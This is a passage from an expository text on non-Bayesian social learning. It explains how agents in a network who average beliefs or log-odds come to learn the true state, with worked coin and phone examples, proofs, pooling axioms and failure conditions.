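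An August 2011 working paper by Jadbabaie and colleagues contains a more extreme case that they left out of the published version. An agent M, whom they compare to a far-reaching news outlet, has great influence on almost everyone and pays very little attention to others. M's signals are uninformative, and M gives the truth a prior of zero. Only an obscure agent, A, has a positive prior on the truth, and only another obscure agent, S, has informative signals. At first everyone's views move towards M's, including those of A and S. But M gives some weight to public opinion, so the network is strongly connected and everyone, including M, eventually learns the truth, even though A and S can never tell that this depends on A's prior and S's signals.

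### Two sums that tend to rise

No single agent's belief in the truth is a submartingale under this rule. A well-informed agent with a badly informed neighbour should expect averaging to drag her down. The proof therefore follows the group as a whole. It gives each agent j an *influence weight* vⱼ, defined by

vⱼ = Σ vᵢ aᵢⱼ, with the sum over all agents i, including j,

and scaled so that the influence weights add up to 1. An agent's influence thus depends on how much weight others give her and on how influential they are themselves. (In the language of matrices, v is a left eigenvector of the matrix of weights, with eigenvalue 1.) In a strongly connected network, every influence weight is positive. For Ana and Ben with the coin, the equation for Ana reads v_Ana = 0.5 v_Ana + 0.25 v_Ben, so her influence is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3. The person with no information counts twice as much as the person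 who has all of it.

Averaging by itself leaves the influence-weighted sum of beliefs unchanged. Suppose Ana believes 0.6, Ben believes 0.5, and no signal arrives. Ana moves to 0.55 and Ben to 0.525, but the weighted sum is 0.533 both before and after. Only signals can change it. For the true state, the expected change, given everything that has happened so far, is

Σ vᵢ aᵢᵢ μᵢₜ(θ*) Dᵢₜ, where Dᵢₜ = Σ [ℓᵢ(s | θ*) − mᵢₜ(s)]²/mᵢₜ(s).

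The outer sum is over agents and the inner sum over signals s. Dᵢₜ measures the error in agent i's forecast and is the same expression that gave a lone Bayesian's expected gain in the previous section. Since no term is negative, the weighted sum is a submartingale. It cannot exceed 1, so it converges with probability 1 by the martingale convergence theorem. At the first toss, Ben contributes nothing to the expected change because his forecasts are always right, and Ana contributes 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16, or about 0.013.

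So far, the limit could be zero. Everyone's belief in the truth might fade away, and the expected changes would then vanish without anyone having learned anything. To exclude this, the proof applies the same weights to the logarithms of the beliefs. The log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so

log μᵢₜ₊₁(θ*) ≥ aᵢᵢ log μᵢₜ(θ*) + aᵢᵢ log[ℓᵢ(ωᵢₜ₊₁ | θ*)/mᵢₜ(ωᵢₜ₊₁)] + Σ aᵢⱼ log μⱼₜ(θ*).

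The expected value of the middle logarithm is the relative entropy of the true signal distribution with respect to the agent's forecast, which is never negative by Gibbs' inequality. Multiplying by the influence weights and adding up shows that Σ vᵢ log μᵢₜ(θ*) is also a submartingale. It can never rise above zero, since no belief exceeds 1, so it converges to a finite limit. (The logarithms exist only once every belief in the truth is positive, so the argument starts after the contagion has finished.)

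If an agent's belief in the truth came arbitrarily close to zero, its logarithm would fall without bound. The other agents' logarithms are at most zero, so they could not offset the fall, and the sum would have no finite limit. Since the sum does have a finite limit, every agent's belief in the truth eventually stays above some positive floor, which depends on the signals that arrive. Jadbabaie and colleagues state at this point that each agent's belief in the truth converges to a positive number, but this does not follow from the convergence of the sum alone. Parasnis and colleagues derive only the floor, which is enough for the rest of the proof.

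### From a settled sum to correct forecasts

Because the influence-weighted sum of beliefs converges, its changes from one period to the next tend to zero, and so do its expected changes. Every term vᵢ aᵢᵢ μᵢₜ(θ*) Dᵢₜ in the expected change is at least zero, so the terms cannot offset each other and each must tend to zero. The same argument does not work for the actual changes, because one agent's signal may raise the sum while another's lowers it, so the total change can be small even when both movements are large.

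The influence weight is bounded away from zero because the network is strongly connected, the self-reliance because of condition (b), and the belief in the truth because of the floor. The fourth factor in that term, the forecast error Dᵢₜ, must therefore go to zero, so every agent's forecast of her next signal becomes correct.

With the coin, this is enough for Ana to learn the true state. Her forecast of heads is 0.3 + 0.4μ, where μ is her belief in A, so it can approach 0.7 only if μ approaches 1. But with three or more states, an agent can forecast one period correctly while believing only in false states. The agent in the first section did this when she split her belief evenly between fault rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and the true rate was 0.5.

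Such an agent could not keep her forecasts correct for long. If a fault occurs, Bayes' rule moves her to a belief of 0.8 in the worst state, which implies a 0.68 chance of another fault. If no fault occurs, the implied chance of a fault next time is 0.32. Her neighbours contribute the same amount to her new belief in both cases, because she averages in what they believed last week. If her self-reliance is 0.5, her next forecast differs by 0.18 between the two cases, so at least one forecast must miss the true 0.5 by 0.09 or more. This contradicts the result that one-period forecasts become correct.

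Jadbabaie and colleagues turn this idea into a proof by induction for runs of any length. Suppose an agent's forecasts for runs of k − 1 signals become correct. They then settle to fixed numbers, so the next signal can hardly change them, whatever it is. The probability she gives to a run of k signals must therefore approach the probability of the first signal times that of the remaining k − 1, and both are correct in the limit. For a lone Bayesian, the result is immediate, because her forecast for a run is a product of successive one-period forecasts. The induction is necessary because this no longer holds when agents average with their neighbours between signals.

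### From correct forecasts to the true state

An earlier version of the theorem assumed that every agent has a *revealing signal*, one that is more probable in the true state than in any state she can distinguish from it. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011) showed in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* that this assumption was unnecessary. In their example, the signal is H or T, and H has probability 1/3 in the true state, 1/4 in θ₁ and 3/5 in θ₂. Neither signal is revealing, because H is more probable in θ₂ than in the true state, and T is more probable in θ₁ than in the true state.

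The run H, T, T does better. Its probability is 0.148 in the true state, 0.141 in θ₁ and 0.096 in θ₂. An agent's forecast for this run is the average of these three numbers, weighted by her beliefs. Her forecast has to approach 0.148, the largest of the three, which is possible only if her beliefs in θ₁ and θ₂ both tend to zero. Because 0.141 is close to 0.148, even a forecast within 0.1% of the correct value allows a combined belief of up to 2% in the two false states.

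The run works because it contains H and T in the proportions in which the true state produces them. In any such run, the average log likelihood ratio in favour of the truth equals the relative entropy, which is positive for every state the agent can distinguish from the truth, so a suitable run always exists. (If the true probabilities are irrational, a long enough run can match them as closely as necessary.) Each agent therefore rules out every state that her own signals can distinguish from the truth. If a state is observationally equivalent to the truth for her, every run has the same probability under both, so she can keep giving that state positive probability without making her forecasts less accurate.

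The last step shows that if one agent rules out a false state, the whole group does. Suppose that agent i's belief in a false state θ tends to zero. Her new belief is a sum of non-negative terms, including aᵢⱼ μⱼₜ(θ) for each neighbour j, where the weight aᵢⱼ is fixed and positive. Her belief can therefore tend to zero only if every neighbour's belief in θ does, even for neighbours whose own signals carry no information about θ. The same then holds for the neighbours' neighbours, and so on through the network. In the coin example, Ana's belief in B tends to zero, so Ben's must as well, because she gives his belief half the weight after every toss. By condition (d), each false state can be ruled out by some agent, so every agent's belief in the true state tends to one.

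### Seven people in a ring

Jadbabaie and colleagues illustrate the theorem with seven agents in a ring. Each agent hears only the next one, and agent 7 hears only agent 1. The eight possible states are the true state θ* and seven false ones, θ₁ to θ₇. Agent i sees H with probability i/(i + 1) if the state is θᵢ and with probability 1/(i + 1)² in every other state. She can learn from her signals whether the state is θᵢ, but she cannot use them to distinguish the other seven states from one another.

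If agent 1 started with equal beliefs in all eight states and listened to nobody, she would rule out θ₁ and assign 1/7 to each of the others forever. No other agent could do better alone. The agents' evidence also differs in quality. For agent 1, H has probability 1/2 in θ₁ and 1/4 otherwise, which gives a relative entropy of 0.13 per signal. For agent 7, the probabilities are 7/8 and 1/64, and the relative entropy is 1.97, about fifteen times as much. The theorem still applies, so all seven agents learn that θ* is true, even if only one of them gives it a positive prior.

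In the ring, the last step of the proof also goes through the agents in the opposite order to the spread of evidence. Evidence against θ₁ starts with agent 1 and reaches agent 7, who listens to her, then agent 6, and so on to agent 2. In the proof, agent 1's belief in θ₁ cannot vanish unless agent 2's does, which in turn requires agent 3's to vanish, and so on. The orders can differ because the proof establishes what must be true in the limit, not how the group gets there.

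### One-way influence and evidence that nobody can see alone

If Ben stops listening to Ana but she still gives his belief half the weight in hers, his belief stays at 0.5 because his signals are uninformative. Ana keeps averaging with that 0.5, so even an endless run of heads would only bring her belief in A towards 0.66, and an endless run of tails would bring it towards 0.34. Her forecast probability of heads stays between 0.44 and 0.56. The correct probability is 0.7, so she never learns the truth or forecasts correctly.

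Jadbabaie and colleagues use a version of this example to show that they cannot simply drop strong connectivity. In their version, the listener's signals are perfectly informative, so she would have learned the truth from a single observation if she had ignored the other agent. Perfect signals violate the paper's assumption that every signal is possible in every state, but learning also fails in the coin example, which does not use them. The proof fails because Ben ignores Ana, which makes her influence weight 0 and his 1. The influence-weighted sum is therefore Ben's belief, and its convergence does not imply that Ana's belief converges.

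If Ben gives Ana even 1% of his weight, her influence rises to about 0.02 and the theorem applies again, so both of them eventually learn the truth. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and the expected rise in the weighted sum at the first toss is only 0.0008, compared with 0.013 when he gave her 25%.

The direction of a one-way link can determine whether everyone learns the truth. If Ana ignores Ben and Ben listens to Ana, she learns the truth as a lone Bayesian and he learns it from her, although the network isn't strongly connected. Strong connectivity is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. Molavi and Jadbabaie are right that none of conditions (a) to (c) can be relaxed in general, but particular networks can do without (a) if the people who ignore everyone else can learn by themselves.

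Salami and colleagues use their variant of the rule to study one-way influence between groups. Some groups only send information and others receive it, and each group may face a different true state. The sending groups are strongly connected and learn their own states. Under some conditions, the receivers' beliefs end up centred on the senders' true states, whatever the receivers' own signals indicate, which Salami and colleagues call "mind-control". Receivers can therefore be wrong about their own state, and different receivers can settle on different beliefs.

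Condition (d) fails in the first section's example of two coins that always match in one state and always differ in the other, because each coin alone is fair in both states. It would also fail if the coins matched 90% of the time in one state and 10% in the other. The proof still holds up to the point where all forecasts become correct, but correct forecasts don't let either agent rule out a state.

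In such a case, no signal ever changes the influence-weighted sum, so the agents converge to the average of their priors, weighted by influence. With the unequal weights that Ana and Ben used for the coin, priors of 0.8 and 0.4 lead to 0.53 if Ana holds the higher one and to 0.67 if Ben does. Parasnis and colleagues prove more generally that, in networks that stay well connected, all agents' beliefs converge to a common limit even if several states remain observationally equivalent to the truth for everyone. If signals have helped to rule out other states, that limit can depend on chance as well as on the priors and the weights.

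### Networks and weights that change

The 2012 theorem assumes that the weights people give each other never change. Parasnis and colleagues keep the averaging rule but let the network change at random, with each period's weights independent of earlier ones and of the signals. Everyone still learns if, in addition to conditions (c) and (d), each agent's influence stays above a fixed positive level on average and well-connected stretches keep recurring. During each such stretch, every agent must noticeably influence a set of agents who rely on their own signals and whose combined signals are as informative as those of the whole group. A positive prior, such as Carla's, must also be able to reach everyone early on.

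The gaps between these stretches may grow without limit. Suppose each period's weights are drawn at random from a few patterns, and in every pattern the weights each agent receives, including from herself, add up to 1. Everyone then has equal influence. If one pattern is complete silence, the group will almost surely go through runs of silent periods of every length. The agents still learn if the other patterns connect them well enough.

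Silence is harmless in this example because conversation always resumes. Jadbabaie and colleagues warn that disagreement may persist, even in a strongly connected network, if people's influence on their neighbours fades over time. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) find that the attention agents give to others can shrink towards zero without causing this problem in their model, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/t, as 1/√t does. Someone who stops listening sooner may settle on a view before the group's evidence reaches her, and she then cannot pass that evidence on to the people who listen to her.

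Oukaci and colleagues also let agents pool beliefs in different ways, including weighted averaging, and change methods over time. Their agents pool beliefs before applying Bayes' rule. Their theorem allows this variety but requires signals to be independent across agents and every agent to start with a positive belief in every state. If all agents use averaging, only one needs to start with a positive belief in the true state, because an average is positive if any of its components is. But the theorem also permits geometric means, which are zero if any component is zero.

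## Combining neighbours' odds instead of averaging their beliefs

Averaging beliefs destroys the running total of evidence in an agent's log-odds, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Agents preserve this total if they average their log-odds instead. They also learn the truth in a strongly connected network, and the proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. But their rule works much less well when an agent has ruled out the truth from the start.

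### The log-linear rule

Under the *log-linear rule*, in the order used by Molavi and colleagues (pool first, then apply Bayes' rule), agent i's log-odds between any two states θ and θ̂ become

log[μᵢₜ₊₁(θ)/μᵢₜ₊₁(θ̂)] = log[ℓᵢ(ωᵢₜ₊₁ | θ)/ℓᵢ(ωᵢₜ₊₁ | θ̂)] + Σ aᵢⱼ log[μⱼₜ(θ)/μⱼₜ(θ̂)],

with the sum over agent i herself and her neighbours. Suppose that the weights aᵢⱼ are positive, never change and add up to 1 for each agent. The rule then has the property of *unanimity*: an agent whose neighbours all agree with her and with one another keeps the common belief until her next signal. (Other weights can prevent learning.) In terms of beliefs, her pooled belief in each state is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the beliefs in that state.

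In the earlier example of a coin of kind A or B, if Ana's belief in A is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and Ana weights them equally, averaging gives 0.7. Under the log-linear rule, she takes the geometric mean of the odds, 9 and 1, which is 3, so her pooled belief is 0.75. If she then tosses heads, she multiplies her odds by 7/3, and her belief rises to 0.875, compared with 0.845 if she had averaged.

The two answers move further apart as Ana becomes more certain. If her belief were 0.99, averaging would give 0.745 and the log-linear rule 0.909. If it were 0.9999, averaging would give 0.75 and the log-linear rule 0.99. Moving someone from 0.99 to 0.9999 takes a great deal of evidence, but the average rises by only about 0.005.

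Oukaci and colleagues provide a way to measure this difference by proving that a broad class of smooth pooling rules, including averaging, is equivalent to log-linear rules whose weights depend on the current beliefs. When Ana's belief is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, her log-odds are 2.20, his are 0, and those of their average belief, 0.7, are 0.85. Averaging therefore gives Ana an effective weight of 0.39 instead of 0.5. If her belief rises to 0.99 and Ben's stays the same, her effective weight falls to 0.23.

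Engineers have proposed the same rule for networks of sensors and computers. In *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, by Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate, each node applies Bayes' rule, sends the result to its neighbours, and then pools what it receives. Although the nodes pool last, the beliefs they send follow the pool-first formula exactly. The nodes exchange only beliefs, so they don't need to know one another's likelihoods, or even what kind of signals the others receive.

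### How much each old signal counts

Because the rule is linear in log-odds, substituting it into itself period after period gives a formula for an agent's current log-odds. Let wᵢⱼ(d) be the weight with which agent j's log-odds of d periods ago enter agent i's log-odds today. To find it, multiply the weights along each chain of d steps from j to i, and add up the results for all such chains. (In the language of matrices, it is an entry in the d-th power of the matrix of weights.) An agent's own latest signal has passed through no pooling, so wᵢᵢ(0) is 1 and wᵢⱼ(0) is 0 for everyone else. Then

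log[μᵢₜ(θ)/μᵢₜ(θ̂)] = Σ wᵢⱼ(t) log[μⱼ₀(θ)/μⱼ₀(θ̂)] + Σ Σ wᵢⱼ(t − k) log[ℓⱼ(ωⱼₖ | θ)/ℓⱼ(ωⱼₖ | θ̂)].

The first sum, over agents j, is a weighted average of the agents' prior log-odds. It is zero in Molavi and colleagues' version because they assume that everyone starts with equal beliefs in all states. The double sum is over agents j and periods k from 1 to t.

As before, Ana gives herself and Ben a weight of 0.5 each, while Ben gives himself 0.75 and Ana 0.25. Only Ana's tosses carry information. The table lists the weight of one of her tosses in each person's log-odds.

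| Periods since the toss | Weight for Ana | Weight for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Long run | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The long-run weight is Ana's influence weight from the previous section. Every toss ends up counting one third as much in everyone's belief as it would for a lone Bayesian, regardless of when it took place.

The order of recent tosses still matters. After two heads and then a tail, Ana's log-odds are 0.847 × (0.375 + 0.5 − 1) = −0.106, so her belief in A is 0.47. If the tail had come first, her belief would be 0.72. But ten tosses later, the order of those first three would change her log-odds by only about one millionth.

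Averaging has no such formula, because the effect of a signal depends on the agents' beliefs when it arrives. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (2019) reports simulations of agents who are unsure of their own likelihoods. When these agents average beliefs, they reach a consensus, but its value depends on the order in which their private signals arrived.

The agents' priors receive the same long-run weights as their signals. If Ana starts with a belief of 1% in A and Ben with 50%, their log-odds eventually behave as if both had started at 18%. If they swap priors, the equivalent common prior is 4.5%, because Ben's influence is twice Ana's. In both cases, the priors contribute a fixed amount to the log-odds, whose total keeps growing.

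### Learning from the law of large numbers

The learning proof has two steps. The first follows the influence-weighted sum of the agents' log-odds on the true state θ* over a false state θ. Pooling leaves this sum unchanged, for the same reason that averaging leaves the influence-weighted sum of beliefs unchanged. The sum therefore changes only when signals arrive, and in each period it gains

Σ vᵢ log[ℓᵢ(ωᵢₜ | θ*)/ℓᵢ(ωᵢₜ | θ)], with the sum over all agents i.

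These gains are independent across periods and have the same distribution. Their mean is Σ vᵢ hᵢ(θ*, θ), the influence-weighted average of the agents' relative entropies. No term is negative, by Gibbs' inequality. At least one is positive if some agent's signals distinguish θ from θ*, since every influence weight is positive in a strongly connected network. The weighted sum divided by t then tends to this positive mean, by the strong law of large numbers. For Ana and Ben, the mean gain is 0.339/3, or 0.113 per toss.

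The second step is to show that no agent falls far behind. The weights any two agents put on the same signal approach the same limit as the signal ages, and the difference between them shrinks geometrically. In the table, the difference is 1, then 1/4, then 1/16, and so on. Each toss has a log likelihood ratio of size 0.847, so with equal priors Ana's and Ben's log-odds never differ by more than 0.847 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1.13. This means one person's odds are never more than about 3.1 times the other's. In general, log likelihood ratios are bounded because there are finitely many signals and each is possible in every state, so the gap between any two agents' log-odds is bounded too. Since the weighted sum grows without limit, each agent's log-odds do too, and her belief in θ tends to zero. The same argument applies to every other false state, so everyone learns the truth.

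The published proof by Molavi and colleagues is longer mainly because it also covers weights that decline slowly over time, but it is still much shorter than their proof for averaging. An averager's log-odds don't split into independent terms, so the law of large numbers does not apply to them directly. The *Supplement to "A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning"* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) carries out the averaging proof's induction over longer runs of signals, a step the log-linear proof does not need.

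Unlike the 2012 averaging rule, the log-linear rule can also work without positive self-reliance, because an agent's newest signal enters her log-odds at full weight even if she gives no weight to her own past beliefs. Lalitha and colleagues simulate two nodes that each adopt the other's belief completely before using their own new signals. Both learn the truth, although their beliefs fluctuate more along the way than those of nodes that keep some weight on their own beliefs.

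Strong connectivity still matters, as another of their simulations shows. Four possible states form a two-by-two grid. Node 1 can tell which column contains the true state, and node 2 can tell which row. When they listen to each other, both identify the true state. When node 1 ignores node 2, it remains evenly split between the two cells of the correct column, and node 2 keeps wavering between them, even though its own signals could tell them apart. Node 2 gives half its weight to node 1, whose log-odds between the two cells stay at zero, so each round of pooling halves the evidence node 2 has collected and keeps it from building up.

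### The axioms behind the two rules

Molavi and colleagues derive both pooling rules from general properties, or axioms, instead of assuming either formula. Both derivations assume that pooled beliefs change continuously with the neighbours' beliefs, and both use three axioms:

- *Imperfect recall.* An agent's pooled belief depends only on the current beliefs of herself and her neighbours. Suppose Ben's belief in A is now 0.7. A Bayesian Ana would treat this as good news for A if it was 0.5 last week and as bad news if it was 0.9. Under imperfect recall, she must respond in the same way in both cases.
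- *Label neutrality.* Renaming the states changes only the names. If the phone's possible states are "good", "weak battery" and "bad microphone", Ana cannot trust Ben more about microphones than about batteries, even if he makes calls all day and always keeps his phone on a charger.
- *Monotonicity.* If Ben's belief in "good" rises and his beliefs in the other states do not, Ana's pooled belief in "good" also rises.

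The derivations differ in a fourth axiom, which concerns how beliefs in different states may affect one another. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that Ana's pooled odds between two states depend only on her own and her neighbours' odds between those states. *Separability* means that her pooled belief in a state depends only on her own and her neighbours' beliefs in that state.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about the battery but both give "bad microphone" a probability of 0.5. Ana then makes a test call, which goes well. Her belief in "bad microphone" falls to 0.1, but her odds of "good" to "weak battery" remain 4 to 1 because the call provides no information about the battery. She then pools her beliefs with Ben's, using equal weights.

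| | Good | Weak battery | Bad microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, throughout | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ana before the call | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average before the call | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Log-linear pool before the call | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Ana after the call | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Average after the call | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Log-linear pool after the call | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

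Before the call, both rules make "good" and "weak battery" equally likely. Nobody learns anything about the battery from the call, and the log-linear pool keeps the odds even. The average, however, now favours "good" by 1.4 to 1, because Ana gives more probability to these two states together than she did before, so her view of them counts for more. Averaging therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

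The log-linear rule violates separability instead. Before the call, Ana and Ben agree that "bad microphone" has a probability of 0.5, but their log-linear pool gives it 0.56. Their disagreement about the other two states lowers the geometric mean for each, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 raises "bad microphone". If both had given 0.25 to each of the other two states, the pool would have left "bad microphone" at 0.5.

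The two representation theorems apply when there are at least three states. Imperfect recall, label neutrality, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives together imply the log-linear rule with positive weights. Replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with separability gives a linear rule instead. Under this rule, the pooled belief in each state is a weighted sum of the neighbours' beliefs, with positive weights, plus a constant that is the same for every state. Adding unanimity forces the constant to be zero and the weights to sum to 1, which gives ordinary averaging.

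The proof of the log-linear theorem shows why a third state is necessary. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that some function g turns the neighbours' log-odds between two states into Ana's pooled log-odds between them. Label neutrality makes g the same for every pair of states. Each person's log-odds of "good" over "weak battery", plus those of "weak battery" over "bad microphone", equal those of "good" over "bad microphone". This must also hold for Ana's pooled log-odds, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y) for all lists x and y of the neighbours' log-odds. The only continuous solutions are weighted sums, and monotonicity makes the weights positive.

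The linear theorem uses a similar argument for beliefs. If the neighbours shift probability from "good" to "weak battery" without changing their beliefs in "bad microphone", separability implies that Ana's pooled belief in "bad microphone" stays the same too. Her beliefs in the other two states must therefore keep the same total, and only a linear rule ensures this for every such shift.

With only two states, neither independence axiom restricts the rule. The neighbours' odds between the two states determine their full beliefs, so any pooled odds depend only on those odds. A belief in one state determines the belief in the other, so separability holds automatically. Averaging and the log-linear rule then both satisfy all five axioms, as do many other rules, such as taking the midpoint of the averaged and log-linear beliefs (0.725 in the coin example).

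With three or more states, any rule with imperfect recall other than these two must violate label neutrality, monotonicity or both independence axioms. The theorems do not establish that people pool beliefs in either way. Label neutrality may be the easiest to give up, since people often have good reason to trust different friends on different questions. The theorems also barely restrict the weights, which only have to be positive and may differ from one period to the next.

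### Two Bayesian routes to the same rule

The log-linear form also follows from Bayes' rule if agents misunderstand where their neighbours' beliefs come from. In *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, Levy and Razin (2018) consider people who treat their neighbours' information as independent given the state. Such a person multiplies her neighbours' odds together, which, as Molavi and colleagues point out, is the log-linear rule with every weight equal to 1. Ana did this in the first section when she turned two reports of 0.2 into a belief of 0.06. The result is Bayesian only if the reports are independent. Levy and Razin also use the heuristic to study what happens when people neglect correlation.

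Rahimian and Jadbabaie start from an agent who updates as a Bayesian at the first exchange and repeats the same calculation in every later period. At the first exchange, Ben's belief reflects only his prior and one signal. If Ana knows his prior, she can divide his odds by his prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio of his signal, and then multiply her own odds by it. She later treats each new belief of Ben's as if it, too, reflected only his prior and one signal. Rahimian and Jadbabaie compare this to a person who thinks carefully about a new situation and afterwards acts from habit.

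The weights are again all equal to 1, so an agent with several neighbours counts old evidence repeatedly. Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that, in a strongly connected network, agents who follow this rule can learn the truth only if the network is a ring in which each agent hears one other. With a common prior, each agent in the ring adopts her neighbour's last belief and updates it with her own new signal. In the ring of seven from the previous section, agent 1's belief contains her own latest signal, agent 2's signal from the period before, agent 3's from the period before that, and so on. Her belief therefore includes one signal from each period and counts none twice.

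*Learning without Recall* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2015) extends the idea to other networks by changing the priors that Ana attributes to people. In one version, she assumes each period that she and her neighbours all started from the geometric mean of the beliefs her neighbours now report. The repeated evidence then cancels, and each of her d neighbours gets a weight of 1/d. The weights add up to 1, but Ana has to assume a prior that changes whenever her neighbours' beliefs change. In another version, she picks one neighbour at random each period and uses that person's belief as her prior. Her log-odds again contain one signal from each period, collected along a random path back through the network.

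### One zero prior can remove the truth

Under averaging, one agent with a positive prior on the truth is enough for the group to learn it, as when only Carla thought that the phone might be good. The log-linear rule requires every agent to have a positive prior on the truth. A geometric mean is zero if any of its components is zero, so an agent who rules out a state makes the others rule it out too.

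Suppose the phone is good, and Ana, Ben and Carla start with a belief of 0.5 in "good", but Dora starts with zero. Ben and Carla listen to Dora, so their beliefs in "good" fall to zero the first time they pool. Ana listens to Ben and Carla, so hers falls to zero one period later. All four are then certain that the phone is bad, and no evidence can change their beliefs under Bayes' rule, even if none of their phones ever fails. In any strongly connected network, one person's zero eventually makes everyone's belief zero. Lalitha and colleagues therefore assume that every node initially gives every state a positive probability.

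When several false states remain, the group may still learn which of them best fits the signals. Suppose the coin's probability of heads could be 0.7, 0.6 or 0.1, the true value is 0.7, and Ben has ruled that value out. The solved recursion still applies to the odds between the other two states. Ana's tosses favour 0.6 over 0.1, so she and Ben both become certain of 0.6.

Vetoing a false state does no harm and can save the group from having to rule it out. But vetoes can conflict. If Ana is certain of A and Ben is certain of B, the geometric mean is zero for both states, so the log-linear rule gives no answer. Averaging their beliefs with equal weights gives each state a probability of 0.5.

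Evidence can overcome a very small prior, unlike a prior of zero, because its logarithm is finite. In the original coin example, suppose Ben starts with a one-in-a-million belief in A and Ana starts with even odds. Ben's prior lowers the influence-weighted sum of log-odds by 13.8 × 2/3 = 9.2. The sum rises by an average of 0.113 per toss, so the group needs about 82 tosses on average to make up for his prior, twice as many as Ana would need to overcome the same prior on her own.

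## When pooling beliefs blocks learning

Averaging beliefs and averaging log-odds treat evidence differently, but both bring a strongly connected group to the truth. To find out what the two rules have in common, Molavi and colleagues placed them in a wider class of pooling rules and looked for those that fail. Groups go wrong if they carry forward too much or too little of their old beliefs, or if they let the most extreme person dominate. They can also go wrong under any rule if they stop listening to one another too soon.

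### One number for each state

Suppose Ana reduces the beliefs that she and her neighbours hold in a state to a single number, using the same function ψ for every state. Her pooled odds are then the ratio of two such numbers:

pooled odds of θ to θ̂ = ψ(beliefs in θ) / ψ(beliefs in θ̂).

After pooling, she still applies Bayes' rule to her own new signal. Molavi and colleagues call such a rule *weakly separable*. It is the linear rule if ψ is a weighted arithmetic mean and the log-linear rule if ψ is a weighted geometric mean. In the coin example, Ana's belief in A is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and the weights are equal. The geometric means are 0.671 for A and 0.224 for B, so the pooled odds are again 3.

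The function ψ must be smooth and increase with each neighbour's belief. It must also be *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying every belief by a number c multiplies ψ by c^ρ, for a fixed exponent ρ called the *degree*. Any ordinary mean has degree 1, since doubling every belief doubles the mean.

When everyone holds the same belief, the pooled odds are the common odds raised to the power ρ, the rule's degree. A weakly separable rule therefore satisfies unanimity exactly when ρ = 1. Suppose four friends all believe with probability 0.6 that their phone is good, so their odds are 1.5. With ρ = 2, pooling raises each friend's odds to 2.25, a belief of 0.69, merely because they agree. With ρ = ½, it lowers each friend's belief to 0.55.

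For the log-linear rule, the degree is the sum of the weights. The heuristic that Levy and Razin study gives every neighbour a weight of 1, so it has degree 4 in a group of four who all hear one another. Averaging does not keep the degree low if the agent then exaggerates the result. For example, an agent who averages beliefs in each state and squares the averages before taking their ratio has a rule of degree 2.

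### Too much or too little weight on old beliefs

Molavi and colleagues prove that if all agents use weakly separable rules of the same degree ρ, then all agents mislearn with positive probability when ρ is greater than 1, and all agents remain uncertain forever with probability 1 when ρ is less than 1.

An example with one agent shows why. Ana starts with even odds and tosses a coin of kind A, which lands heads with probability 0.7, so each head adds 0.847 to her log-odds of A and each tail subtracts 0.847. Suppose she doubles her log-odds before each new toss (ρ = 2). After t tosses, the first counts 2^(t−1) times as much as the latest, while all the later tosses together count only 2^(t−1) − 1 times as much. The first toss therefore always determines which state she favours. If it is a tail, her belief in A falls to 0.3 and stays there as long as every later toss is a head. One more tail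 at any point sends her towards certainty of B. Since the first toss is a tail with probability 0.3, that is also the probability that she ends up certain of the wrong state.

Now suppose she halves her log-odds before each toss (ρ = ½). Even if every toss is a head, her log-odds cannot exceed 0.847 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 1.695, so her belief in A never exceeds about 0.845. A single tail after a long run of heads returns that belief to almost exactly 0.5. The latest toss outweighs all the earlier ones together, so she leans towards B after every tail, which happens in 30% of periods however long she continues.

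Learning suffers less when ρ is closer to 1. If Ana multiplies her log-odds by 1.1 each time, she has about a 3% chance of mislearning. If she multiplies them by 0.9, her belief can reach 0.9998 but keeps fluctuating.

In a network, the proof tracks x, the highest pooled log-odds that any agent has on the true state over a false one. Let y be the largest log likelihood ratio among the agents' new signals. In the next period, x is at most ρ(x + y). When ρ is below 1, this inequality caps x at the sum of a geometric series, as it did Ana's log-odds. When ρ is above 1, a long enough run of misleading signals at the start makes x so negative that no later signals can make up for it. The run must last long enough to turn every agent against the truth, including those it reaches only through other agents. Such a run may be very unlikely, but it has positive probability because it lasts a finite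 number of periods.

The weights need not add up to 1 in every period. In their supplement, Molavi and colleagues let all agents multiply their pooled log-odds by a factor that changes over time, and prove that log-linear learners still reach the truth under two conditions. The total weight on all past signals must grow without limit, and any single signal's share of that total must shrink at least as fast as some negative power of t. Someone who multiplies her log-odds by 1 − 1/(t + 1) after toss t meets both conditions. Each signal's weight is then proportional to its toss number, so after a hundred tosses the fiftieth counts half as much as the last.

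Ana can fail to learn the truth even if the factor tends to 1. Suppose she multiplies her log-odds by 1 + 2/t after toss t, so that she triples them after the first toss, doubles them after the second, and hardly changes them after the thousandth. The weights of the tosses are then in the proportions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, .... The weights of all the later tosses add up to at most 1/2, the weight of the first, so the first toss again decides what she comes to believe.

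### How a pooling rule can bend

Unanimity only restricts what agents do when they agree. When they disagree, a rule of degree 1 can still lean heavily towards one side. To measure this, let eⱼ be agent j's *influence* on the pooled number for a state: if her belief in that state rises by 1%, ψ rises by about eⱼ per cent. In symbols, eⱼ = ∂ log ψ / ∂ log xⱼ, where xⱼ is her belief. The *logarithmic curvature* between two neighbours j and l is

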